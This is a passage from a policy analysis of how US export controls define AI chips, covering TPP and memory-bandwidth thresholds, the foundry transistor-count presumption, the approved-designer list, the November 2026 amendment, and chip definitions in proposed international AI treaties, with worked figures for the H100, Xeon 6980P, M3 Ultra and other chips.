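An exemption would still need a definition of a CPU, and CSET's list shows why this is difficult. It includes the D1, which Tesla designed to train neural networks. If the D1's cores make it a CPU, a designer could build an accelerator from many small general-purpose cores with large matrix engines and claim the exemption. A limit on memory bandwidth would make that harder.

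CSET also noted that CPUs depend heavily on licensed designs. A Chinese company can license an instruction set or a finished core from a firm such as Arm and build its own processor. CSET argued that if the United States keeps its controls on finished CPUs, it should restrict those licences too.

### Staying below a line by disabling units

Chip makers can get below a threshold without a new design by turning off part of an existing chip, either with microcode (low-level software that the processor loads when it starts) or by blowing tiny fuses on the die. Intel disabled the AVX-512 instruction set on its 2021 Alder Lake desktop processors, first with microcode and later with fuses. Export rules had nothing to do with that decision, but it shows how easily a CPU maker can remove an instruction set from a finished design. The method matters to a regulator because an owner may be able to avoid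 or reverse a software change, while a blown fuse is permanent.

Turning off AMX would put the 6980P outside both tiers at any clock rate it can reach. With vector instructions alone, its 128 cores would each do 256 operations per cycle, giving a TPP of about 840 at 3.2 GHz. The processor would still run databases and websites as well as before. Intel could also keep AMX and sell the chip with 91 cores, which would put it in the lower tier with a TPP just under 4,800 at 3.2 GHz.

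GPU makers have actually done this for the Chinese market. CSET lists Nvidia's A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and GeForce RTX 4090D, along with China-specific versions of Intel's Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max. The H20 fits the 2023 thresholds closely. It uses the same die as the H100, but Nvidia cut its peak to 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

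A TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put the H20 in the lower tier. Nvidia kept the memory fast, at 4.0 trillion bytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35 trillion, so the H20 can produce text for a single user faster than an H100 with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

TPP is a poor way to separate accelerators from CPUs. The H20 is an accelerator, but the Xeon 6980P, a CPU, has 1.8 times its TPP even at base clock. Any TPP threshold low enough to count the H20 as an accelerator would therefore count the Xeon as one too.

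### Designed or marketed for data centres

The marketing test is meant to exclude consumer products, and it currently works well for the hybrids. AMD and Nvidia sell the MI300A and Grace Hopper for supercomputers and AI data centres, and neither company could credibly claim otherwise. Apple sells the M3 Ultra in desktop computers, and Strix Halo is used in laptops and small desktops. GB10 is a closer case, because Nvidia derived it from a data-centre product and sells it to AI developers. But buyers use it as a desktop machine, and its TPP is about 2,000, so it too is outside 3A090.

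The test does not separate CPUs from accelerators, because makers also sell server CPUs for data centres. AMD describes its EPYC 9006 series as the "World's best server CPUs for cloud, enterprise, and AI". Intel (2026) launched the Xeon 6+ as one of several data-centre products, alongside news of its AI accelerators. Anyone who identified AI hardware by its advertising would have to include both.

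A test based on intended market also depends on the seller's description, which can change while the silicon stays the same. Nvidia has used one die design, the AD102, in both the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40 data-centre card. The test also doesn't account for where a chip is later used. Cloud companies rent out Macs housed in data centres, and Apple runs some of its own AI services on servers with chips from the same family as those in its computers. A Mac chip used in a data centre is not necessarily one that Apple designed or marketed for data centres.

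The Bureau recognised the problem in 2023, when it asked companies how to define such chips more precisely. The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed excluding mass-market goods, which shops sell from stock without restriction and users can install without much help. It would be easy to check whether the M3 Ultra qualifies. But the exclusion would also exempt gaming cards with a total processing performance above 4,800 from the notification they now need, even though a buyer can put many of them in one building.

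The association suggested defining a data centre as "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data", with a complex network, computing and storage. It hoped this would separate the places where companies train models from the scattered equipment that only runs them. But the definition would cover an ordinary web host as well as a centre full of H100s, so it does little to identify AI facilities. The association also suggested exploring more precise technical limits, such as a minimum computing capacity. A seller would then need to know how its customer planned to use the chips.

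### Adding memory bandwidth

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth a criterion alongside TPP. Officials used to presume they would refuse exports of advanced chips to China. Since January 2026, they have reviewed applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must also meet other conditions, such as shipping China no more than half the total TPP they have shipped to American customers for the same product, and having an independent US laboratory test samples from each shipment.

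These limits are just above the specifications of particular products. AMD's MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, and the rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, billion bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for individual review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| MI300A | 15,700 | 5,300 |
| Grace Hopper | 15,800 | 4,000 to 4,500 |
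| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Xeon 6980P | 4,200 to 6,700 | 845 |
| M3 Ultra | About 1,500 | 819 |

The Xeon's figure follows from Intel's test system, which has 12 memory modules per processor, each transferring 8 bytes 8.8 billion times per second.

Grace Hopper's GPU can use both its own memory and the CPU's, which complicates measuring its memory bandwidth. The Bureau's definition covers all the memory a chip can reach, inside or outside the package, except memory at the far end of a link whose traffic the exporter has already counted as "interconnect bandwidth". An exporter can therefore count the GPU's link to the CPU's memory as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Grace Hopper qualifies either way. A future hybrid that drew much more of its data through such a link might stay under the memory bandwidth limit only if the exporter counted the link as interconnect bandwidth,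 which exporters must report but the rule doesn't limit.

The January 2026 rule uses memory bandwidth to separate very powerful accelerators from less powerful ones, without changing the scope of 3A090. Bandwidth would be more useful as a minimum for coverage under 3A090. Every data-centre accelerator and hybrid in the table has at least 3,350 billion bytes per second, while neither the Xeon nor the M3 Ultra has more than 845. If 3A090 covered only chips above 2,000, it would exclude the Xeon at every clock rate. The regulator could then lower the TPP threshold to include the H20.

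This approach has the same weakness that undid the 2022 rule. A chip would be covered only if it met both conditions, so its maker could escape by failing whichever was easier to give up. Some accelerators are already designed with slow memory. Intel's planned data-centre GPU, Crescent Island, uses LPDDR5X instead of HBM and would probably escape the rule. Slow memory makes a chip less useful for answering one user quickly, but it matters less for large batches and long prompts, which depend more on arithmetic speed.

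### When ordinary chips cross a fixed line

Intel's 6980P, released in September 2024, was the first server CPU with matrix engines to exceed a total processing performance of 4,800, if performance is calculated at the all-core turbo rate. At its base rate of 2.0 GHz, the chip falls short and would need 147 cores to pass 4,800, only 19 more than it has.

AMD's export figures can be used to estimate how fast the performance of CPUs without matrix engines is growing. The highest APP among its first EPYC processors, from 2017, was 0.2458, while the EPYC 9965 of 2024 has 5.391. This 22-fold increase in seven years amounts to a doubling about every 19 months. The 9965 has 192 cores. If each can do 256 operations per cycle, like an Intel core with vector instructions, its TPP is about 1,200 at 3 GHz. At that rate of growth, a successor would reach 4,800 after two more doublings, around the end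 of 2027.

Design choices can move that date by years. Intel's newest server processors, the Xeon 6+ series, have up to 288 small cores that lack even AVX-512, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ 'Clearwater Forest' puts 18A in the data center*. According to Intel's specifications, one of them, the Xeon 6980E+, has 264 cores and an all-core turbo frequency of 2.7 GHz. Its vector units are half as wide as those for AVX-512, so its TPP would be about 730, a ninth of the older 6980P's. If the same cores had AMX, it would be 11,700. AMD and Intel face a similar choice with ACE, their shared matrix extension, because a full-speed version does 16 times as many operations per cycle as the slowest one.

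The RTX 4090, a desktop product, is also over the 4,800 line, with a TPP of about 5,300, which is why Nvidia made the slower 4090D for China. GB10, a desktop hybrid, had a TPP of about 2,000 when it launched in October 2025. If such chips double in speed every two years, one will reach 4,800 in 2028. Apple's M5 Ultra must be closer to the line than the M3 Ultra was, since its GPU has matrix engines. If these products crossed the line, their makers would have to notify the Bureau before sending them to China, but would not face a full licence requirement.

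Phones will take longer to reach the threshold. An NPU with a TPP of 560 would have to become between eight and nine times as fast, which would happen around 2033 if its performance doubled every two years. At the much slower rate measured for 16-bit arithmetic between Apple's M1 and M4, it would take until the early 2040s. The earlier date is more likely because the matrix engines in the phone's GPU and CPU also count.

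A fixed limit on a whole data centre likewise allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 200 of the newer GPUs with a TPP of 60,000 each. If 3A090 covers the Xeon, the limit is about 2,900 processors at the base clock rate and 1,800 at the turbo rate.

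Regulators can revise a threshold, and they have also replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older formula with APP and set new control levels. The change followed an agreement among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls.

Raising the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 10,000 and keeping the density test would take the 6980P out of the upper tier at any of its clock rates. Few accelerators with a single large die would leave the tier. On a die the size of the H100's, the density limit of 5.92 corresponds to a TPP of 4,819, which is almost the same as the current TPP threshold. The change would make more difference for packages with several dies. Nvidia could slow two H100-sized dies to a TPP of 4,700 each and put them in one package, which would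 have a total TPP of 9,400 and a density of 5.8, below both limits.

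## Lines a foundry or packager can check

A foundry can't work out a chip's TPP from what it sees on the production line. It needs the clock rate, the number of enabled units and the precision each unit supports, and it usually gets these from the customer. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore added tests based on features that manufacturers can observe themselves: the process node, the number of transistors and the presence of HBM.

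### The 2023 warning sign

US export rules include "red flags", circumstances that oblige an exporter to investigate before shipping. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added one for foundries, Red Flag 19, which applies to any chip, computer or assembly that contains both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau says such a product very probably needs a licence, whatever the customer claims about its performance. A foundry that can't determine whether it needs a licence should ask the Bureau for advice or apply for one.

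This test sorts the test chips well. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the MI300A has 146 billion, by their makers' counts, and both have HBM, so they trigger it. So does Grace Hopper. The Xeon 6980P, the M3 Ultra and the phone chip don't, because none of them has HBM. The test also catches the H20, the slowed-down H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H20's TPP is lower than the Xeon's, but blowing fuses to disable part of a die doesn't reduce the number of transistors on it.

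CSET, the Georgetown research centre that studied which CPUs the export rules cover, objected that the warning sign misses CPUs. Some Xeons exceed the performance thresholds but have no HBM, so a foundry would get no warning about them. That is a fault if the aim is to enforce 3A090 as written, but leaving them out is right if the aim is to identify AI accelerators. HBM is still an imperfect guide, because Intel has sold a server CPU with 64 gigabytes of it, the Xeon Max, and plans a data-centre GPU with none, Crescent Island.

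The Bureau instead objected that 50 billion transistors is too high. The H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,800 and 80 billion transistors, or about 200 TPP per billion transistors. A chip of similar design would need only 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800. It would need only 8 billion to reach a TPP of 1,600, which is enough for the upper tier if the chip's performance density is as high as the H100's.

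Customers also lie about performance. The Bureau described persistent attempts to get around the rules through intermediaries and shell companies. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die that Sophgo had ordered matched one in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. A foundry often can't check such an order against the design file, for contractual or technical reasons, so the Bureau used the node and the transistor count, which manufacturers can verify.

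### The presumption in the foundry rule

The Bureau's foundry rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof for logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packager exporting such a chip must presume that it belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. Without the second presumption, a phone chip would be exempt as a consumer product.

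Every test chip uses a process well within these limits, so the node doesn't distinguish between them. The limits also cover many everyday chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes as a decade old and mentions chips for televisions and cars among those affected.

A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

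1. The designer is on the Bureau's approved list, or has a provisional status called "authorised", and supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it out of the upper tier.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit.
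3. A packager on a second approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. When Apple exports phones or a distributor resells Xeons, the ordinary tests of performance and marketing apply. A low transistor count doesn't change a chip's legal classification. A data-centre chip with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 5,000 is still in the upper tier, but its foundry no longer has to presume that it is.

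The Bureau expected the rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year. Foundries ship far more designs than that, so the Bureau must have assumed nearly all would qualify for one of the exemptions.

### The limits and their dates

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security republished in February 2025 raises the limit to 35 billion for exports completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter".

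The rule doesn't mention 2028. On a literal reading, a chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029. The Bureau presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. The February correction fixed a different error, in the table of licence requirements, and an amendment in April 2026 also left these dates unchanged.

A worse error comes a few lines later, where a paragraph meant to restate the presumption applies it to chips "below 30 billion transistors", the reverse of what the exemptions say. The rest of the rule makes the intended meaning clear enough, but the wording is hard to follow. The law firm WSGR sets out the transistor test as two conditions that a foundry must meet together.

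### Counting transistors on the test chips

Under the rule, a die's estimated transistor count is its area multiplied by the transistor density the process allows. For a package with several dies, the manufacturer adds up the estimates. The result is usually too high because real designs don't fill every part of a die that densely. Analysts usually put the H100's process family at about 140 million transistors per square millimetre. Multiplied by the chip's 814 square millimetres, that gives 114 billion transistors, compared with the actual 80 billion. An overestimate is safe for clearing small chips, because if the estimate is under the limit, so is the true count. In close cases, the foundry may instead use design software to count the transistors in the layout file, but its contract may forbid it to analyse that file.

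Foundries don't publish a single transistor density for each process, because density depends on which types of circuit a designer chooses. The estimates below for the H100, the hybrids and the Xeon therefore assume 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a low figure close to the H100's actual average of 98 million. The range for the phone chip assumes 200 to 300 million, roughly the densities of TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre generations.

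| Chip | Logic die area, mm² | Density needed to reach 30 billion, million per mm² | Estimate, billion | Maker's count, billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 814 | 37 | At least 81 | 80 |
| Grace Hopper (GPU package) | 814 | 37 | At least 81 | 80 |
| MI300A | About 2,400 | 13 | At least 240 | 146 |
| Xeon 6980P | 1,794 | 17 | At least 179 | Not published |
| M3 Ultra | Not published | Unknown | 184 or more | 184 |
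| A20 Pro phone chip | About 100 | 300 | 20 to 30 | Not published |

The density assumption affects the result only for the phone chip. All the others exceed 30 billion transistors by a wide margin, and the Xeon and the M3 Ultra would also exceed the later limits for chips without HBM. Grace Hopper's CPU needs a separate estimate because it comes in its own package. Nvidia doesn't publish the die's area, but at the H100's average density, any die larger than about 300 square millimetres exceeds the 30-billion limit.

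Even at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate for the MI300A exceeds AMD's own count by nearly 100 billion.

A transistor limit separates phone chips from large chips, whether or not the large chips are accelerators. The M3 Ultra has more than twice as many transistors as the H100 but about a tenth of its TPP. Per billion transistors, the H100 has a TPP of about 200, the Xeon about 23 at its base clock and the M3 Ultra about 8. Apple uses most of its transistors for CPU cores, graphics, video circuits and cache. The limit also affects laptops. The M3 Max, which is half of an M3 Ultra, has 92 billion transistors. The basic M4 of 2024 has 28 billion, but an estimate based on its area could easily put it over 30 billion.

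### How the limit drifts

As manufacturing improves, a fixed number of transistors takes up less silicon:

| Density, million per mm² | Area that holds 30 billion, mm² | Area that holds 40 billion, mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (roughly a 16-nanometre process) | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 100 (close to the H100's real average) | 300 | 400 |
| 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 300 | 100 | 133 |

Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres, so no single die made at 16 nanometres could reach 30 billion transistors. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone chip of 100 square millimetres would have 20 billion, comfortably below the limit. At 300 million, the same chip would have exactly 30 billion and would not meet the rule, which requires a count below 30 billion.

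Without HBM, such a chip would pass in 2027 under the limit of 35 billion transistors but, on a literal reading, fail in 2028, the missing year. From 2029, the limit of 40 billion would let it pass until its density reached 400 million transistors per square millimetre. That would take two process generations if each raised density by a fifth.

The transistor limit is due to rise from 30 billion in 2025 to 40 billion in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year, which is slower than phone chips have grown. Apple's went from 4.3 billion transistors in the A11 of 2017 to 19 billion in the A17 Pro of 2023, or 28 per cent a year. Density is improving more slowly than it used to, so phone chips may not keep up that pace, but the A17 Pro already had nearly two-thirds as many transistors as the 2025 limit.

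Raising the limit faster would keep phone chips under it but also let through stronger accelerators, because AI chip designers are getting more performance from each transistor. Nvidia's newer GPUs with a TPP of 60,000 have 208 billion transistors, which is a TPP of about 290 per billion transistors, compared with 200 for the H100. A chip built the same way would have a TPP of about 8,700 with just under 30 billion transistors and about 11,000, or 70 per cent of an H100's, with 39 billion. The higher limits apply only to chips without HBM, which makes such an accelerator less attractive, but one with cheaper memory could still use the additional transistors.

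A limit on die area would be steadier for phones. The A11 measured about 88 square millimetres and the A20 Pro about 100, so the size hardly changed in nine years. But the amount of AI computing allowed under an area limit would grow. At the H100's performance density, 150 square millimetres gives a TPP of about 2,900. If the two dies in one of Nvidia's newer GPUs are each about as large as an H100, 150 square millimetres at that GPU's density gives about 5,500.

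A customer could also get around either limit by splitting the computing among several packages. The foundry rule counts all the dies in a package together, so a customer can't hide a large chip by dividing it into four dies and having a packager join them. But four packages with 25 billion transistors each can go on one circuit board, and each would pass separately. The links between the packages would be slower than links inside a package, which matters more for training a large model than for answering many separate requests.

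### Exempting small chips and ignoring dummy transistors

The transistor test would cover fewer ordinary chips if the Bureau exempted any chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors or didn't count dummy transistors.

Exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors would release most of the chips that nobody suspects of being accelerators. At 30 million transistors per square millimetre, the exemption would cover any 16-nanometre die smaller than 333 square millimetres. There is a small risk that it would also cover a powerful accelerator. A 10-billion-transistor chip with the H100's ratio of performance to transistors would have a TPP of about 2,000, enough for the upper tier if it was for data centres. With the ratio of Nvidia's newer GPUs, its TPP would be 2,900. Limiting the exemption to chips without HBM would reduce this risk and have little effect on the makers of television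 and car chips.

Designers add dummy transistors, which do no computing, so that each layer of the chip prints evenly. They don't affect the rule's area-based estimate, in which the foundry multiplies transistor density by area. They matter only if the foundry counts transistors from the layout file, because the Bureau's text includes both "active and passive" transistors. Leaving them out would give a fairer figure for a chip close to the limit, such as a 2-nanometre phone chip, but the foundry would need even more access to the customer's design to work out which transistors are dummies.

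### The approved designers

The designers of the chips counted above are all on the approved list, so none of those counts decides what happens to a test chip. The Bureau's original list of January 2025 has 33 companies, including Apple, Intel, Qualcomm, AMD, Nvidia, Tesla, Cerebras, MediaTek and the payments company Block.

When TSMC makes the A20 Pro, Apple can therefore supply a statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, so TSMC doesn't need to estimate its transistor count. The same applies to the M3 Ultra, even though it has 184 billion transistors. Approval doesn't clear the H100 or the MI300A, since an accurate datasheet would show that both are in the upper tier. But it makes them easier to manufacture, because an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies send controlled chips to private firms for production or storage, outside Macau and the embargoed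 countries, if an approved or authorised company designed them.

Intel designs and makes the Xeon, and is also one of the 24 approved packagers. The foundry rule may not apply to Intel's own products, because the Bureau has described a front-end fabricator as a company that makes chips someone else designed. If the rule does apply, Intel has to state a TPP, which again depends on the clock rate. The statement would overcome the presumption at 2.0 GHz but not at 3.2 GHz.

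The technical line is still the old TPP line, and the foundry relies on the designer to say which side of it a chip is on. The Bureau chose the companies by criteria that describe the company rather than the chip: its record of complying with export controls, its history of buying advanced chips, the location of its headquarters and its ability to prevent diversion.

It is reasonable to rely on such companies because they have a lot to lose from a false statement, and anyone can buy an iPhone or rent an H100 and measure its speed. A shell company that orders one batch of wafers and disappears offers neither safeguard. The approved list is probably the most practical way to let honest trade continue.

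It is much less useful as a definition. Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors. By Xiaomi's figures, so does its XRING O1, which TSMC makes on a die of 109 square millimetres. Both are ordinary flagship phone chips, but Apple can use the designer exemption and Xiaomi can't, because the Bureau excludes companies with headquarters in China. It argues that they could be pressured to give foundries false information. A rival government could say the same about American companies, so a list like this would be hard to use to verify an agreement between the two governments.

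Designers that aren't on the list can qualify as authorised if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that the United States groups with its export-control partners. They must have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and must give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau. A vetting form covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

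This status is temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, only companies that have applied for full approval can be authorised, for 180 days from the date they applied. A company that applies on the last day will lose the status on 29 June 2027 unless the Bureau has approved it. The Bureau expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. A small Taiwanese or German designer that doesn't apply will have to rely on the transistor count after the cut-off.

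### What changed on 19 November 2026

The latest amendment removes the transistor-count exemptions for designers in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted oversight of companies in those countries that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster says the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

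The most detailed account is *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in South Korea's Electronic Times. It lists the countries as those in three US groups of countries of concern, which include China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The stated target is Chinese-backed companies that set up in Southeast Asia, divide an AI design into parts below the transistor limit and order the parts from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

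| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | Designer's statement of TPP and density | No change |
| Based or owned in China or another embargoed country | Transistor count | Licence needed, unless an exception applies |
| Based or owned in any other listed country, neither approved nor authorised | Transistor count | Must win approval or get a licence |
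| Based and owned in countries not listed, neither approved nor authorised | Transistor count | Transistor count |

For Chinese designers, the process node is now the only technical threshold the rule applies at the foundry. An 80-square-millimetre television chip made at 16 nanometres has about 2.4 billion transistors, less than a tenth of the limit. Before the change, TSMC or an approved packager could clear the chip by counting its transistors. Now it needs a licence, as an accelerator does, unless an exception applies.

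The same amendment also narrowed the rule's reach. Under the February 2025 text, a chip that failed to overcome the presumption needed a licence for any destination. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license AI chips globally, which the Bureau has now formally rescinded. The presumption therefore appears to matter mainly for exports to the listed countries and to companies whose parents are in an embargoed country.

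### What is known of enforcement

For much of the foundry rule's existence, it was unclear how strictly foundries had to follow it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule depended on the Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement, so a foundry could have argued that the presumption was suspended too. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the checks on foundries' customers.

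Some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to a person with direct knowledge cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements. They may have been legal, because a designer could keep each package below 30 billion transistors and still have a chip that does useful AI work.

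The foundries reacted quickly to the amendment. TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained licences, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, as long as these don't use HBM or advanced packaging. Those older processes use planar transistors and fall outside the presumption, so TSMC's conditions on them go further than the node test requires. TSMC has also begun checking customers' major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders from subsidiaries in Europe, Japan and the United States.

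Samsung has also paused some shipments. Citing the Financial Times, 박 (2026, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*) names Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers in China. Not all their orders have stopped, and nobody has confirmed the scale of the pause. 박 expects the amendment to affect phone chips too, because it restricts their makers' ability to avoid the licence requirement by proving that the chips aren't for AI. An industry source expected Washington to grant licences for consumer phone chips, but warned that waiting for them could seriously disrupt production.

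## Lines drawn by purpose in proposed international agreements

The American list of approved designers excludes Chinese companies, so an agreement between the United States and China would need a definition of an AI chip that both governments could accept. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which would track chip production. Those six need a definition that works before anyone has bought or used the chip.

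### What the proposals cover

The most detailed definition comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, meant to prevent AI that far exceeds human ability at every mental task, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and move most AI chips into monitored facilities. It defines AI chips as specialised integrated circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs, TPUs (Google's AI accelerators), NPUs and other accelerators. Hardware built for other purposes may also count if owners can effectively repurpose it. The draft leaves the precise definition to an annex that it doesn't include.

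Other proposals cover the question more briefly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adopt the US export criteria. They warn that the criteria may not last, because frontier AI work may not always need specialised hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether CPUs and consumer GPUs could also be used to break an agreement.

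*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on AI-specialised hardware because its specialisation makes it much faster at AI than other hardware. But the paper notes that the best consumer GPUs are nearly as capable, so an agreement might have to cover those too, or require makers to limit their AI performance.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of "state-of-the-art" AI chips, each with its own ID. The chips that meet this definition change as technology improves, which raises the question of how to treat older ones. The H100 was state of the art in 2022 and no longer is, but a data center full of H100s can still train a large model.

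### Whether a chip has one main purpose

Scher and colleagues don't argue for the word "primarily", but the case for it would rest on three assumptions: each chip has one main purpose, an outsider can find out what it is, and it predicts how buyers will use the chip. If all three hold, a regulator can sort chips before they ship and leave phones and office servers alone.

The H100 clearly has a main purpose. The MI300A's main purpose is harder to identify, because AMD planned its parts for both scientific computing and AI. AMD could argue that the MI300A isn't primarily for AI, but that argument would be much weaker for the MI300X, even though the two chips contain the same GPU dies.

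The draft's definition has three parts, and they give different results for the test chips:

| Chip | Primarily for AI? | Type named in the draft? | Usable for AI anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, alone or in Grace Hopper | Yes | Yes, a GPU | Yes |
| MI300A | Arguable | Contains a GPU | Yes |
| Xeon 6980P | No | No | Yes, mainly with small models or beside a GPU |
| M3 Ultra | No | Contains a GPU and an NPU | Yes, even with very large models for one user |
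| Phone processor | No | Contains a GPU and an NPU | Yes, with small models |

The phone processor shows the problem with naming NPUs in the definition. Its NPU is primarily for AI, but the chip as a whole isn't. The definition applies to integrated circuits, and a phone's NPU is only one block of one, so the better reading excludes the phone processor. The drafters may have been thinking of Huawei, which calls its Ascend data-centre accelerators NPUs. They list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system built from 384 Ascend chips, as an example of hardware the treaty would cover.

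The sentence on repurposed hardware is a bigger problem. Programmers have already run language models on every chip in the table, so a literal reading could include them all. The draft says only that such hardware "may" count, without specifying how well it has to perform.

Scher and colleagues quote other wordings from older treaties as precedents. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts equipment "especially designed or prepared" for work with certain nuclear materials. A protocol on laser weapons covers those designed to blind people as their only combat function "or as one of their combat functions", so nobody has to decide which function is primary. Applied to chips, the protocol's wording would clearly cover the MI300A, but it would also cover the phone and the Xeon, since Apple and Intel designed them partly to run AI.

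### Whether an outsider can find out what it is

The designer's stated purpose is not enough to determine what a chip is for when the same die design goes into both gaming and data-centre cards.

A regulator could instead look at how much of the chip serves AI arithmetic. One rough measure is TPP per billion transistors. The H100 has the highest value, about 200, followed by the MI300A at 108. The Xeon reaches at most 37, the phone processor is between 19 and 28 counting only its NPU, and the M3 Ultra is lower still. A line at 60 would sort the test chips correctly, and it fits the intended meaning of "primarily" fairly well.

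The measure has weaknesses. Nvidia's H20 has a ratio of only 30 because Nvidia disabled so much of the H100 die to make it. An inspector could solve that by judging the die as designed, with nothing disabled. It would be harder to stop a designer from lowering the ratio by adding cache or CPU cores, which take up silicon but are also useful. The measure also depends on TPP, which a foundry usually has to get from its customer.

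### Whether purpose predicts use

Harack and colleagues' efficiency argument is the best reason to think that it does. Training a large model on anything other than H100s takes longer and costs more, so hardly anyone would buy thousands of Xeons for the job.

However, this describes buyers who are free to choose. Under a treaty that tracked every H100, a government that wanted to cheat would compare the Xeon with having no accelerators. Substitutes would therefore become more attractive as the treaty worked better. How far the government could get with them would depend on how many chips it could pool.

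A chip's purpose also does not limit what its owner can run on it. Harack and colleagues point out that even if a government knows the size of a rival's data centre and the hardware inside, the data centre could have many uses if that hardware is general-purpose. JUPITER, for example, runs both simulations and AI.

Scher and Thiergart considered whether designers could enforce a purpose by making chips that can run models but not train them. Some existing chips lack the operations needed for the backward pass of training, but a skilled adversary could probably move those operations to other chips or approximate them, much as programmers have done with phone NPUs. Scher and Thiergart think such chips would work better for domestic regulation, because companies are less capable than states and more likely to obey the law.

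### The limit of 16 H100s

The treaty's notes say that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips. Because purpose won't settle every case, the treaty uses computing capacity instead for groups of chips. It would require monitoring for any group with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity (a TPP above 253,184) or accelerator memory (more than 1,280 gigabytes).

The figure of 16 H100s follows from the treaty's limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level above which a training run requires approval. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the ban begins. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

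Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require licences only starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively. They can leave larger groups of chips unlicensed because they ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations. With 100 unmonitored H100s, a training run could reach the stricter draft's ban threshold in about four months.

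The limit gives very different results depending on whether one counts arithmetic or memory:

| Product | Number that exceeds the computing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| MI300A | 17 | 11 |
| Grace Hopper | 17 | 14, or 3 if the CPU's memory counts |
| Xeon 6980P | 38 to 61 | 2 with a terabyte each, if ordinary memory counts |
| GB10 | About 130 | 11, if shared memory counts |
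| M3 Ultra | About 170 | 3, if shared memory counts |
| Phone with 16 gigabytes | About 450 | 81, if shared memory counts |

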